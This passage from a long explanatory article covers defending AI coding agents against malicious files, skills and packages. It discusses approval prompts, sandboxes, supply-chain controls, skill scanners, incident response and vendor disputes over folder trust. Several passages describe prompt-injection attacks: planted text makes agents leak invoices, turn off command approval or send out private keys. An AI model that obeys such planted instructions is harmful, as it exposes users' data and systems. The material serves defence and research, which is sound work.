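If a task requires all three, the agent should be supervised by a person or through another reliable method. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's check because it also covers an agent's ability to make changes. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete a company's database, but can't send anything out, passes Willison's check but fails Meta's rule.

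Suppose a team wants an agent to fix bugs that strangers report in its private product. The agent would read the reports, see the private code and submit changes. To follow the rule, the team would have to choose a safeguard, such as having an employee rewrite the reports, letting the agent work only on a part of the code that is already public, or requiring a person to approve each change. The rule doesn't determine which option is best.

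The rule has limits. Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that this combination can do harm even without private data. In NVIDIA's test, for example, Codex added an unwanted delay to a program without needing any secrets. Meta has since revised the diagram and describes the rule as a supplement to other precautions.

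Deciding what counts as untrusted is also difficult. The internal coding agent in Meta's example accepts only material from approved authors, which doesn't help if an attacker has taken over an approved author's account.

The rule applies to one session at a time, but files remain on the disk between sessions. An agent might read a stranger's website in a session without private data and save some notes. If the agent opens those notes in a later session with private data, it is reading untrusted text in that session too.

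### What human approval catches

Both Willison's check and Meta's rule may end by asking a person for approval. Anthropic's paid testers caught few dangerous commands, and even fewer after they had seen many prompts. Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

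*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't give enough information; some cases involved both. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

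*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that users who click "allow" a hundred times may be tired or in a hurry, and don't necessarily trust the agent. A tool that learns from those clicks to approve similar actions automatically could therefore approve actions that users don't trust the agent to take.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference could be due to chance. Careful code review can't make up for this because some actions never appear in the finished code, such as when an agent reads a secret and sends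 it elsewhere.

Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents said they approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Knowing about risks probably doesn't make people careless. Heavier users may hear about more problems and see more approval prompts, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

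Better approval prompts may help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but planted text makes the agent copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary approval prompt gives no hint that the report contains the full invoices.

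| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

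Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to decide as they did with the shortest prompt. Developers at work might do worse, because nearly all their prompts are harmless and they have less reason to expect an attack.

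Since attention is limited, it makes sense to save prompts for actions that are hard to undo or that affect something outside the sandbox:

- publishing a package, changing a shared branch or deploying to production
- sending private data to a new address or account
- using a credential that the task doesn't obviously require
- deleting data that has no backup
- changing the agent's settings or leaving the sandbox

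Auto mode also blocks most of these actions by default. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Ordinary edits inside the project don't need an approval prompt each time, because the developer can review them together and reverse them with version control.

### The same repository in three setups

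A freelance developer receives an unfamiliar repository from a possible client and asks an agent to get it running. As in the 0DIN demonstration, the setup downloads a malicious program, and the agent runs it.

On a normal laptop, the agent runs without a sandbox, under the freelancer's own account. In the restricted setup, the whole agent runs in a sandbox on the same laptop. It can write to the project and a few folders it needs, but it can't read the freelancer's other files, and it can contact only the model service and a package registry. The disposable machine is a rented virtual machine with ordinary internet access that contains the repository and none of the freelancer's credentials. The agent still must log in to the model service, so the freelancer gives it a separate key with a low spending limit.

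| What the malicious program could do | Normal laptop | Restricted sandbox | Disposable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or change this project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read other clients' work | Yes | No | No, it isn't there |
| Steal GitHub, npm or cloud credentials | Yes | No | No, they aren't there |
| Read the agent's login | Yes | Probably, because the agent needs it | Yes, but only the limited key |
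| Send data out | To any address | Only to allowed addresses | To any address |
| Change the agent's settings for later sessions | Yes | Possibly, unless the user also protects those folders | Only until the machine is gone |
| Reach other devices on the freelancer's network | Yes | No | No |

The middle column depends on careful configuration. If the freelancer turned on Claude Code's command sandbox but kept its defaults, the program could read other clients' work and any credentials stored in files. Network limits would then be the main protection against theft.

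The disposable machine protects the freelancer best, even though the program can contact any address from it. The attacker could still use the machine against other people, so it's worth limiting its connections. This setup is also the least convenient, because the freelancer has to prepare a new machine and can't easily use private packages or databases. The restricted sandbox is probably more practical for daily work on a team's own code.

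If the freelancer takes the job, some of the code may eventually have to run on the laptop. Copying the whole folder back could copy the malicious program too, so it's safer to transfer only the changes the freelancer has reviewed and to keep running the client's project in a sandbox.

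## How can teams keep malicious files and packages out?

A sandbox limits the damage after a malicious file reaches an agent. Teams can also stop many such files earlier by checking them when they arrive, when someone adds them to a project, and when a tool installs or updates them. Each check catches different problems. Reading AGENTS.md can reveal a harmful sentence that a package verification tool would miss, but it won't reveal that an attacker has swapped a package on a registry.

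### Getting a clean copy of a project

When a client offers a project as an archive, the team can ask for the repository's address instead and clone it into a new folder. Cloning avoids the Git flaws that Manifold reported and leaves out any stray files in the sender's folder. The address should come from the project's own website or from someone the team knows, because a search may turn up a lookalike repository.

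A cloned repository can still contain malicious settings files, so it's worth looking through an unfamiliar project on GitHub's website or in an editor's restricted mode before opening it with an agent.

In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, David (2026) advises against ever starting an agent in Downloads or another folder the user doesn't control. This works with any browser, and some browsers may add protection. BleepingComputer found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save a file to Downloads without asking by default, though they show a notification, while Brave asked first.

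People may start an agent in Downloads to tidy the folder or to work on a file they have just saved. If they only need to work on the file, they can move it to an empty folder and start the agent there. They can do the same with a file in a shared or synchronised folder. The agent then won't automatically load an instruction file that happened to be next to it, though the file itself may still contain planted text.

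### Reviewing the files that direct agents

Instruction files, skills and settings files need the same review as program code, because they can have the same effects. SafeDep believes that almost nobody reviews settings files. The change that added Miasma's files to mantine-datatable appeared to come from an automated account and had a title about updating dependencies, so a busy maintainer could easily have skipped it. But a real dependency update doesn't need to change Claude Code or Cursor settings. A rule that flags any change to those settings files would have caught it.

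GitHub and GitLab can require an owner's approval before a change to certain files is merged. The team lists the files that direct its agents and editors, and names one or two owners for them. Changes to this list also need an owner's approval, because otherwise an attacker could remove an owner's name before changing the other files.

Owners should check which programs a settings file starts and which servers it contacts, and how an instruction file or skill would change what an agent does. If a hook runs a script, the script needs the same protection as the hook. Owners should read the source text rather than a formatted preview, because the agent reads the source.

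This rule works only on branches where the team enforces it, and Miasma avoided protected branches. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can also turn the rule off, so it's safer not to use that account for everyday work. Reviewers also miss attacks, as the people who checked READMEs in Kao and colleagues' study did, although an owner would at least be looking for them.

### Lockfiles and hashes

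Projects often allow a range of versions of a dependency, such as any release of version 4. A lockfile records the exact version the team's tools selected, along with the versions of that dependency's own dependencies. It usually also records a hash, or fingerprint, of each package. If someone later replaces the package file on the registry, its hash no longer matches and the installation stops.

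A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the team recorded the hash. If the package was malicious from the start, the lockfile ensures that every colleague gets the same malicious package. Package managers can install strictly from the lockfile or update it during installation, and build servers and agents should normally install strictly from it. That way, when an agent adds a package, the new entry appears as a change that someone can review. Lockfile changes can run to thousands of lines, so a reviewer may do best to look for unfamiliar package names.

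Small scripts often have no lockfile. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a harmless script named a dependency without pinning it to a specific version. If a malicious version was published after the script had been reviewed, the script would install it the next time it ran. Reviewers couldn't have caught the malicious code because it didn't exist yet. Pinning the version would have prevented this with almost no effort.

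### Trusted publishing and provenance

A lockfile protects a team from later changes to a package version it has already locked, but not from a malicious new version the team decides to install. Whether an attacker can publish such a version depends partly on how the package's maintainer proves their identity to the registry.

Build servers have traditionally used a long-lived token to publish packages, and the axios attacker published with one. With trusted publishing, the maintainer tells npm which repository and which release process may publish the package. When that process runs, GitHub confirms its identity to npm with a signed message, and npm returns a credential that expires within minutes. npm advises maintainers to forbid publishing by token once trusted publishing works, since an old token would otherwise remain usable.

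npm's documentation describes the short-lived credentials as impossible to extract or reuse, but that is too optimistic. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, an attacker managed to run code inside the release process of the open-source project TanStack. The attacker's code extracted a credential there and used it to publish directly to npm.

npm also creates signed provenance automatically when a public package comes from a public repository through trusted publishing on GitHub or GitLab. As the Miasma packages showed, valid provenance doesn't rule out an attacker who controls the project's own release process. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* notes that npm's trusted publishing accepted those packages too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised package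 with valid provenance from September.

Some developers think authors should sign packages with their own keys. Others reply that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026). Staged publishing handles that problem better because the build server can only submit a release, and a maintainer must approve it with a second login step before anyone can install it. Since September 2026, maintainers can approve a release only after npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). An attacker who controls only the build server can't approve a malicious release, but a maintainer who approves everything could still let it through.

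### The flaw that npm fixed in October 2026

Researchers at Bloom Security found a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. npm identified a repository by its name, so if a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository without updating npm, someone else could claim the old name on GitHub and publish new versions of the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month.

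A version published this way would have had valid provenance. The provenance would have listed the attacker's repository, but that repository had the maintainer's old name, so someone checking quickly might not have noticed anything wrong.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June. GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later and announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing arrangement now expires after two days unless the maintainer publishes with it. The first successful release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity, which nobody can take over by claiming a name.

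GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether it also tied older arrangements to a permanent identity, so a maintainer who has ever renamed or moved a repository should delete the old arrangement and create a new one. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw. Adebayo (2026) mentions in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing an affected package, but the package was "affected" only in the sense that an attacker could have taken it over.

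### Restricting installation scripts

Many packages come with a script that runs during installation, for example to compile part of the package. Malware often uses these scripts because they run even if nobody uses the package. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs them for dependencies unless the project allows it. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) recommends committing the list of allowed scripts with the project. Changes to the list then appear in review. A person should approve any additions to the list, because an agent trying to get a project running may simply add whatever scripts are missing from it.

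Figures from PyPI suggest that blocking installation scripts could stop a lot of current malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4 percent of 219 malicious Python packages found there in 2024 acted during installation. The rest, about a dozen, acted when a program loaded or used the package, so the block wouldn't have stopped them. Attackers can move their code out of the installation step, so the benefit will probably shrink. The npm restriction also doesn't block a project's own scripts, so it wouldn't protect someone who clones a malicious project and installs it.

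### Waiting before installing new releases

Registries tend to remove malicious versions quickly. In August 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx were available for only four to five hours, though thousands of developers lost credentials in that time, according to *Dependency cooldowns* (2026). A team that waits a few days before installing any new release would avoid most attacks of this kind. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

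The cost is that useful releases arrive late too, including urgent security fixes. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that:

- without a wait, a team has a 5 percent chance each year of installing a malicious release
- a seven-day wait prevents 80 percent of those installations, in line with Woodruff's eight out of ten
- the team needs ten urgent security fixes a year, and each day without one brings a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in
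- a break-in and a malicious release do equal harm

Delaying all ten fixes by seven days adds 70 days of exposure. The chance of at least one break-in during that time is 1 − 0.999^70, or about 6.8 percent. If the team exempts security fixes but the exemption misses one of the ten, the delay adds only seven days of exposure, and the chance is about 0.7 percent.

| Policy | Chance of installing a malicious release | Added chance of a break-in | Approximate total |
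|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Seven days for every release | 1% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Seven days, with security fixes exempt | 1% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Under these assumptions, waiting for everything is worse than not waiting, so the policy is worthwhile only with the exemption. A team whose product isn't reachable from the internet might put the daily risk at 0.01 percent instead. Delaying all ten fixes would then add only 0.7 percent, and even waiting for everything would help.

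The exemption may miss a fix because tools identify security updates by a published advisory. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, proposes a security update only once the advisory exists, according to *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026). If the maintainers release the fix before publishing the advisory, the wait applies in between. This wait may matter less if projects are slow to adopt the fix anyway. In one sample of 31 proposed updates from that study, Dependabot had opened nine before the vulnerability became public, but the projects didn't adopt the fix until afterwards.

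Dependabot now waits three days by default before it proposes an ordinary update, but it exempts security updates (Ose and Steindler, 2026, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*). Before this default, only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had chosen to wait, most commonly for seven days (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). Another project had misspelled the setting, so its updates were not delayed.

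A wait in Dependabot doesn't cover packages that a developer or an agent installs directly. Bloom estimates that agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, so the package manager on that machine needs a wait too. pnpm, an alternative to npm, has imposed a one-day wait by default since April 2026, while npm supports a wait but leaves it off by default, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

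*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to discover malicious versions by installing them first. If everyone waited a week, attacks that are found only through their victims would be found a week later. But security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims, and a delay gives them time to do so. The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss. Datadog notes that waiting also does nothing about accidental flaws in versions that have been available for a long time.

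### Approved skills and extensions

Skills and extensions need similar controls, but the tools for checking their versions are less mature. A team can keep a list of approved ones and block the rest. For skills, it can also store its own copy of each approved skill in a repository. Agents then load the reviewed text, and an owner has to accept any update. This also avoids relying on a pin alone, which didn't guarantee the contents in the Plugin4Shell flaw. A stored copy won't help if the skill fetches new instructions or unpinned packages each time it runs, so reviewers should reject or change skills that do.

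Extensions usually update automatically. VS Code now waits two hours before automatic updates, but not before manual updates or new installations, and extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip the wait. Administrators can set a longer wait. Cursor's marketplace offered the altered Claude Code extension for eleven hours, much longer than VS Code's two-hour wait. Even a week's wait might not have helped, because the attacker replaced the stored copy of an existing version. If the wait counted from that version's release date, it could already have ended.

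Approved lists also create work. If approval takes weeks, developers will be tempted to install things privately, where nobody reviews them at all.

### How well do scanners detect malicious skills?

An automated scanner can help teams decide which skills to examine more closely. Researchers usually describe a scanner's accuracy with three numbers. Recall is the share of malicious skills it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

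In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge a skill from its main document and compared it with other scanners. One test used 447 harmless skills and 1,500 malicious ones from groups that weren't in the training data. A second used 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills, all from sources that weren't in the training data. The precision figures below follow from these numbers.

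| Scanner | Test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | Unfamiliar attacks | 95.6% | 3.3% | 99% |
| SkillScreen | Unfamiliar sources | 97.3% | 36.0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, without examples | Unfamiliar attacks | 72.1% | 0.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5, without examples | Unfamiliar sources | 42.8% | 0.9% | 99% |
| SkillSpector, NVIDIA's pattern-based scanner | Unfamiliar attacks | 10.5% | 0.7% | 98% |

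SkillScreen was good at detecting new kinds of attack but bad at recognizing new kinds of harmless skill. In one source, 90 malicious skills differed from 90 harmless ones only in their commands, and SkillScreen flagged all 180. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones. SkillScreen also doesn't read a skill's scripts, so it can miss malicious code in them.

The precision figures look excellent mainly because most of the skills in both tests were malicious. In a marketplace, hardly any are. If a share *b* of skills is malicious, and the scanner has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, its precision is

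*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The next table applies SkillScreen's better result, with 95.6 percent recall and 3.3 percent false alarms, to 10,000 skills. The two lower shares of malicious skills are the confirmed shares from Snyk's study of ClawHub and the study of 98,380 skills.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
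| 77%, as in the test | 7,365 of 7,704 | 76 | 99% |
| 1.9% | 182 of 190 | 324 | 36% |
| 0.16% | 15 of 16 | 329 | 4% |

The scanner is equally good in all three rows. In the last one, about 22 of every 23 alarms are false because there are so many harmless skills to flag. The 36 percent false-alarm rate for unfamiliar sources would produce about 3,600 false alarms. GPT-5.5's lower rate would produce only about 70, but it would miss four or five of the 16 malicious skills.

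Results from real registries fit this pattern. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner for Python packages tuned to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Over 37 days, it checked 91,949 packages and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, while raising two false alarms a day. About 55 percent of its alarms were correct, and there were few enough for a registry's staff to handle.

For *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé scanned about 134,000 skills in three marketplaces. They reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand and confirmed 131 as malicious. They report 83 percent precision, but 131 out of 359 is 36 percent, or 59 percent including 80 tools for attacking other people's systems. Recall in the marketplaces is unknown because nobody reviewed the skills that the scanner passed.

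Some studies report only an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks, but 0.807 on a third built around confirmed malicious skills from real marketplaces. An F1 score depends on how many of the tested skills are malicious, so a team can't use it to predict how many false alarms it will get.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a team than for a marketplace. A team that considers 50 skills a year would get about two false alarms at a rate of 3.3 percent, or 18 at 36 percent. Someone can review two flagged skills properly, but people may start to ignore the warnings if there are 18.

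### After a suspected infection

When a developer learns that an agent has installed a malicious package, the first step is to disconnect the laptop from the network, which also stops folder synchronisation from passing altered files to colleagues. If the malware might react to cancelled credentials by deleting files, as Miasma could, it's safer to turn the laptop off before cancelling any. Turning it off loses whatever was in its memory, so a company with a security team should ask that team first.

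The developer shouldn't delete the package or clean up the machine yet, because investigators will want the agent's session records, the lockfile, the package itself and a note of when things happened. Registries stop offering malicious versions, so the package may be hard to get later. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) had to reconstruct 41 such releases from advisories and incident reports. Ideally, someone copies the whole disk. Session records can contain credentials, as the Cursor incident showed, so the copies need protection too.

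The developer should replace exposed credentials before the investigation finishes, because the attacker may already be using them. The developer should do this from a clean machine, since malware on the laptop could capture the new credentials too, and should revoke any old tokens that still work. The replacements should cover everything the laptop could reach, including code hosting, registries, cloud services, AI tools and websites where the browser was logged in. The team should then look for actions taken with the old credentials, such as package versions nobody remembers releasing or new files on rarely used branches.

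The agent's own settings need a separate check because they can affect every later session in any folder. They include hooks, tool servers, permission rules, personal instruction files, installed skills and the address of the model service. Starting the agent on the laptop to inspect these settings may run a malicious hook, so it is safer to read them in a plain text editor, preferably using a copy of the files on a clean machine.

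If the malicious program ran outside a sandbox, a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the laptop is clean. Reinstalling the operating system may take a day, but missing an infection would usually do more harm. The developer should then clone projects from a version that predates the infection and restore settings from an older backup or by hand. Restoring the old settings folder, whether manually or through a synchronisation service, could also restore the malicious hook.

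A blocked attempt, like the one on the Forever customer's machine, needs less work. It may be enough to save a copy of the malicious file as evidence, remove the original and check whether the agent had already changed any settings.

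## Who should prevent this: tool makers, marketplaces or users?

Most of the precautions described so far fall to developers and their teams, who have to review settings files, configure sandboxes and decide which folders to trust. Tool makers could take over some of this work by changing what an agent does with a project's files, and marketplaces could inspect packages and skills before anyone installs them. Security researchers have repeatedly asked tool makers to do more. In their published replies, tool makers mostly agree with the researchers about how the products behave but disagree about what a user accepts by approving a folder.

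### The vendors' case

When Immersive Labs reported that switching a trusted folder to a stranger's version could run the stranger's code, Anthropic replied that Claude Code was "working as designed". In Anthropic's view, trusting a folder covers the repository's settings and anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches. It added that VS Code's workspace trust follows the same model.

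Anthropic fixes flaws that let a project run code before the user has said whether they trust it. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two, which Anthropic had patched by 16 December 2025.

In February 2026 the security company Mindgard told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that after a user approved a project, a change to its settings could start a new program without the user being asked again. All three closed the report as not a bug, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Anthropic expects users to rely on pull requests and code review. OpenAI replied that the user had already trusted the repository. It added that asking again after each change could wear people out, and that several tools might ask about the same change. Google called the behaviour intended.

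The vendors have a good argument. A project's tests and build scripts can also start programs, and they change far more often than its settings. If agents asked the user again only when settings changed, an attacker who could change the repository might put the same code in a test and wait for someone to run it. A dialog in a coding agent won't solve the problem of a team that can't rely on its members' changes. Even Forever, which sells protection against such attacks, sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch in the Downloads case.

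### What users can't see when they approve

Mindgard replies that people don't read "trust this folder" as approval of every future change, including changes by people who haven't joined the project yet. It also considers code review a weak substitute, because the dangerous edit may be one word in a pull request that changes forty files, and the reviewer may not know that this word determines which program starts.

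Mindgard wants agents to record a fingerprint of the settings and of any scripts the settings refer to. If a fingerprint changes, the agent would show what changed and who changed it, then ask the user for approval again.

Cursor made a change of this kind in 2025. It had tied approval of a tool server to the server's name, so someone could replace the command behind an approved name. Cursor released a fix 13 days after Check Point reported the problem. Codex also asks again when a hook's definition changes, so OpenAI evidently doesn't consider every such prompt excessive.

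Mindgard's other example, VS Code, now supports its case less well. Mindgard quotes documentation that requires users to confirm a tool server again after its configuration changes. But Microsoft now says that a project's servers inherit the folder's trust, and tells users to review the servers beforehand, including changes made by others.

Mindgard expects most users to see no extra prompts in an ordinary week, though it gives no measurements. If each project's settings changed once a month, a developer with five projects would see about one prompt a week, and one with 40 projects would see about two per working day. Anthropic's paid testers blocked only about 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts in a session, but both developers would see far fewer prompts than that. Prompt fatigue is therefore a weak reason to reject this prompt, although it's a good reason not to add many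 others.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, from May 2026, makes a narrower objection. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may decide what trust covers, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something Claude Code's trust dialog doesn't mention. The dialog used to warn that a project's tool servers could run code, and let users trust the folder with those servers turned off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about whether the user had created the project or trusted it.

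Adversa compared four command-line agents, all of which could start a project's tool servers as soon as the user accepted.

| Agent | Did the question mention tool servers? | Did it list them? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI had the most informative question, but Google left it off by default.

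Adversa also found that Claude Code's warnings were inconsistent. If a project tried to turn off the agent's permission prompts, Claude Code showed a second warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default answer. It showed no such warning when a project approved its own tool servers, although those servers could run any program with the user's full access. Anthropic declined the report, replying that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that an extra layer of protection on one doesn't mean the other lacks a boundary. Claude Code's dialog now lists permission rules, which is a step towards informed consent.

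Claude Code never shows the trust question in automated runs, so consent is a poor justification for them. The person who set up the job agreed to run an agent, but on a public project a stranger may supply the files later. Adversa advises against running Claude Code this way on untrusted pull requests.

### IDEsaster and shared design choices

The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that, over six months, the researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and their extensions. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Junie and Cline. Marzouk named the collection IDEsaster. Twenty-four of the flaws have identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

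The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate features of the editor. Liu and colleagues, who ran the AIShellJack tests, describe a flaw in Copilot that allowed this. Text planted in a source file could make the assistant change the editor's settings so that commands no longer needed approval. Changing settings is a normal editor function that was fairly safe when only the user could do it.

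Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising result was that general attack methods "affected each and every AI IDE tested". The podcast Resilient Cyber, which interviewed Marzouk, attributes the flaws to the underlying editor layer that many of these products share. Marzouk works at Microsoft, which makes one of the affected products.

This is good evidence that tool makers need to do some of the prevention, because users can't do it for them. A developer who switched from one of the tested editors to another would still have faced much of the same risk. The number of flaws doesn't indicate how often attackers used them, though, and a CVE identifier doesn't show that a vendor has fixed the flaw.

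Vendors seem to have fixed flaws like these one at a time. Liu and colleagues list one Cursor flaw that affected versions before 2.0 and another that affected versions before 2.3. Adversa counts three fixes in Claude Code between October 2025 and March 2026 for settings that a project shouldn't have been able to control. It wants Anthropic to review all such settings together, which would probably take less work than fixing each one after a researcher reports it.

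### Which reports vendors reward

Whether an agent has a vulnerability if it obeys a file in an approved folder depends partly on definition, but the label has practical effects. A recognised vulnerability usually gets a fix and a public record of which version to install. If a vendor calls the behaviour intended, it may get neither, and the researcher who reported it may not be paid.

Anthropic's bug bounty pays for reports of security flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with model content and responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email. An instruction planted in a file does not fit clearly into either category, because the attack depends on both the model's response and the harness that carries it out.

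OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate safety bounty in March for problems that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers planted text that makes a victim's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. In the Downloads case, Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90 percent of attempts, so the attack would meet that threshold if the programme covers Codex.

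A success-rate threshold makes reports easier for OpenAI to check, but it's a poor measure of harm. A malicious instruction that only 5 percent of agents obey would fall well short of the threshold, yet if 10,000 agents read it in a popular package, 500 would obey it.

Google, by contrast, listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent as known issues in Antigravity, its AI code editor, in November 2025, according to Willison. It was working on fixes but wouldn't pay for further reports. Listing the issues is more candid than calling the behaviour intended, but not paying for reports gives researchers less reason to look for new variants while the fixes are unfinished.

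### The case for marketplaces

A marketplace can inspect a skill once for everybody. If 5,000 people each spend ten minutes reading a skill before installing it, they spend about 830 hours in total.

At its better false-alarm rate of 3.3 percent, SkillScreen would flag about 3,400 of the 98,380 skills in the largest study. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, checking them all would take about 850 hours, roughly as long as the 5,000 users would spend on one skill. At SkillScreen's worse rate of 36 percent, the reviews would take almost 8,900 hours. That would be a lot of work for a community website, but those users would spend as much time on only eleven skills.

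Marketplaces can also notice patterns that individual users can't. Someone who read only one of the 85 malicious skills from the same actor might have been reassured by what it said about credentials, but a marketplace could see the same lines in all 85. When a marketplace finds a malicious skill, it can remove the skill before more people install it.

Many marketplaces do much less than this. Liu and colleagues write that publishing a skill takes only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no code signing or security review. Anthropic doesn't audit the security of the connectors in its directory, and it encourages users to write their own tool servers or choose providers they trust.

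Better marketplaces would still miss many malicious files because they never check the settings in a private repository, a client's archive or a file in the Downloads folder. They also can't fully check a skill that fetches new instructions after installation. A marketplace can also fail, as Cursor's did when it delivered the altered Claude Code extension.

### What current guidance asks of each party

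Vendors' guidance leaves much of the checking to users. Microsoft asks them to review a project before trusting it, limit the agent's credentials to the task, and look at the actual changes before merging them. Google tells Gemini CLI users that reviewing the details in the trust prompt can ensure they trust only projects they know are safe. This overstates what the review can do, because a project can also run code through its ordinary program files.

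Liu and colleagues ask more of vendors. They want clearer boundaries around sensitive actions, safer defaults when the source of an instruction is uncertain, and open processes for reporting and fixing flaws. They think developers should keep using these tools but restrict access to sensitive files and stop blindly trusting downloaded rules and skills.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes malicious skills in its top ten for agent skills. Liu and colleagues cite research highlighted by OWASP in which three lines planted in a skill were enough to make an agent send out a developer's private keys. Following the OWASP list is voluntary, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article on prompt injection is also advice, not a legal requirement.

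An employer can make such advice binding for its staff. Claude Code lets a company set rules that override a project's settings, and Adversa recommends using them to block tool servers the company hasn't approved. When a company's Copilot controls apply, VS Code disables Claude and Codex unless an administrator permits them, because the two agents can't enforce those controls. Adversa points out that central rules move the work to a security team without removing it. Freelancers, who have no security team, have to do the work themselves.

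### Who pays for safer defaults?

Some safer defaults barely inconvenience users. If a project's settings try to send certain well-known credentials to a remote tool server, Claude Code sends an empty value instead, according to Anthropic. The few users who need to send one can set it up themselves. Claude Code also asks for trust again each time someone starts it directly in their home folder. Asking each time in the Downloads folder would presumably be no more inconvenient.

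Other defaults get in the way of work. The code editor Zed opens every new project in a restricted mode and doesn't start the project's tool servers or language servers (programs that analyse code for the editor) until the user trusts the project. VS Code's restricted mode disables agents altogether. A developer who wants an agent's help to inspect a suspicious project must either trust the project first, which removes the protection, or examine it another way.

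A vendor that adds such restrictions may lose users to a competitor whose agent starts working at once, while that competitor's users bear most of the damage from an attack. This makes it hard for one company to act alone. Adversa's comparison suggests that the problem is an industry-wide convention. Its proposals for the four agents include a separate question for tool servers, with "no" as the default.

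Who can detect a problem most easily depends on what has gone wrong. An agent can compare fingerprints and find a changed settings file in a fraction of a second, and a marketplace can detect that one account has uploaded dozens of near-identical skills. Only the developer is likely to know whether a client's project has a good reason to contact a particular server. If developers have to check for changed settings by hand after every update, they are doing a job that software could do better, and they have less attention for the decisions that only they can make.
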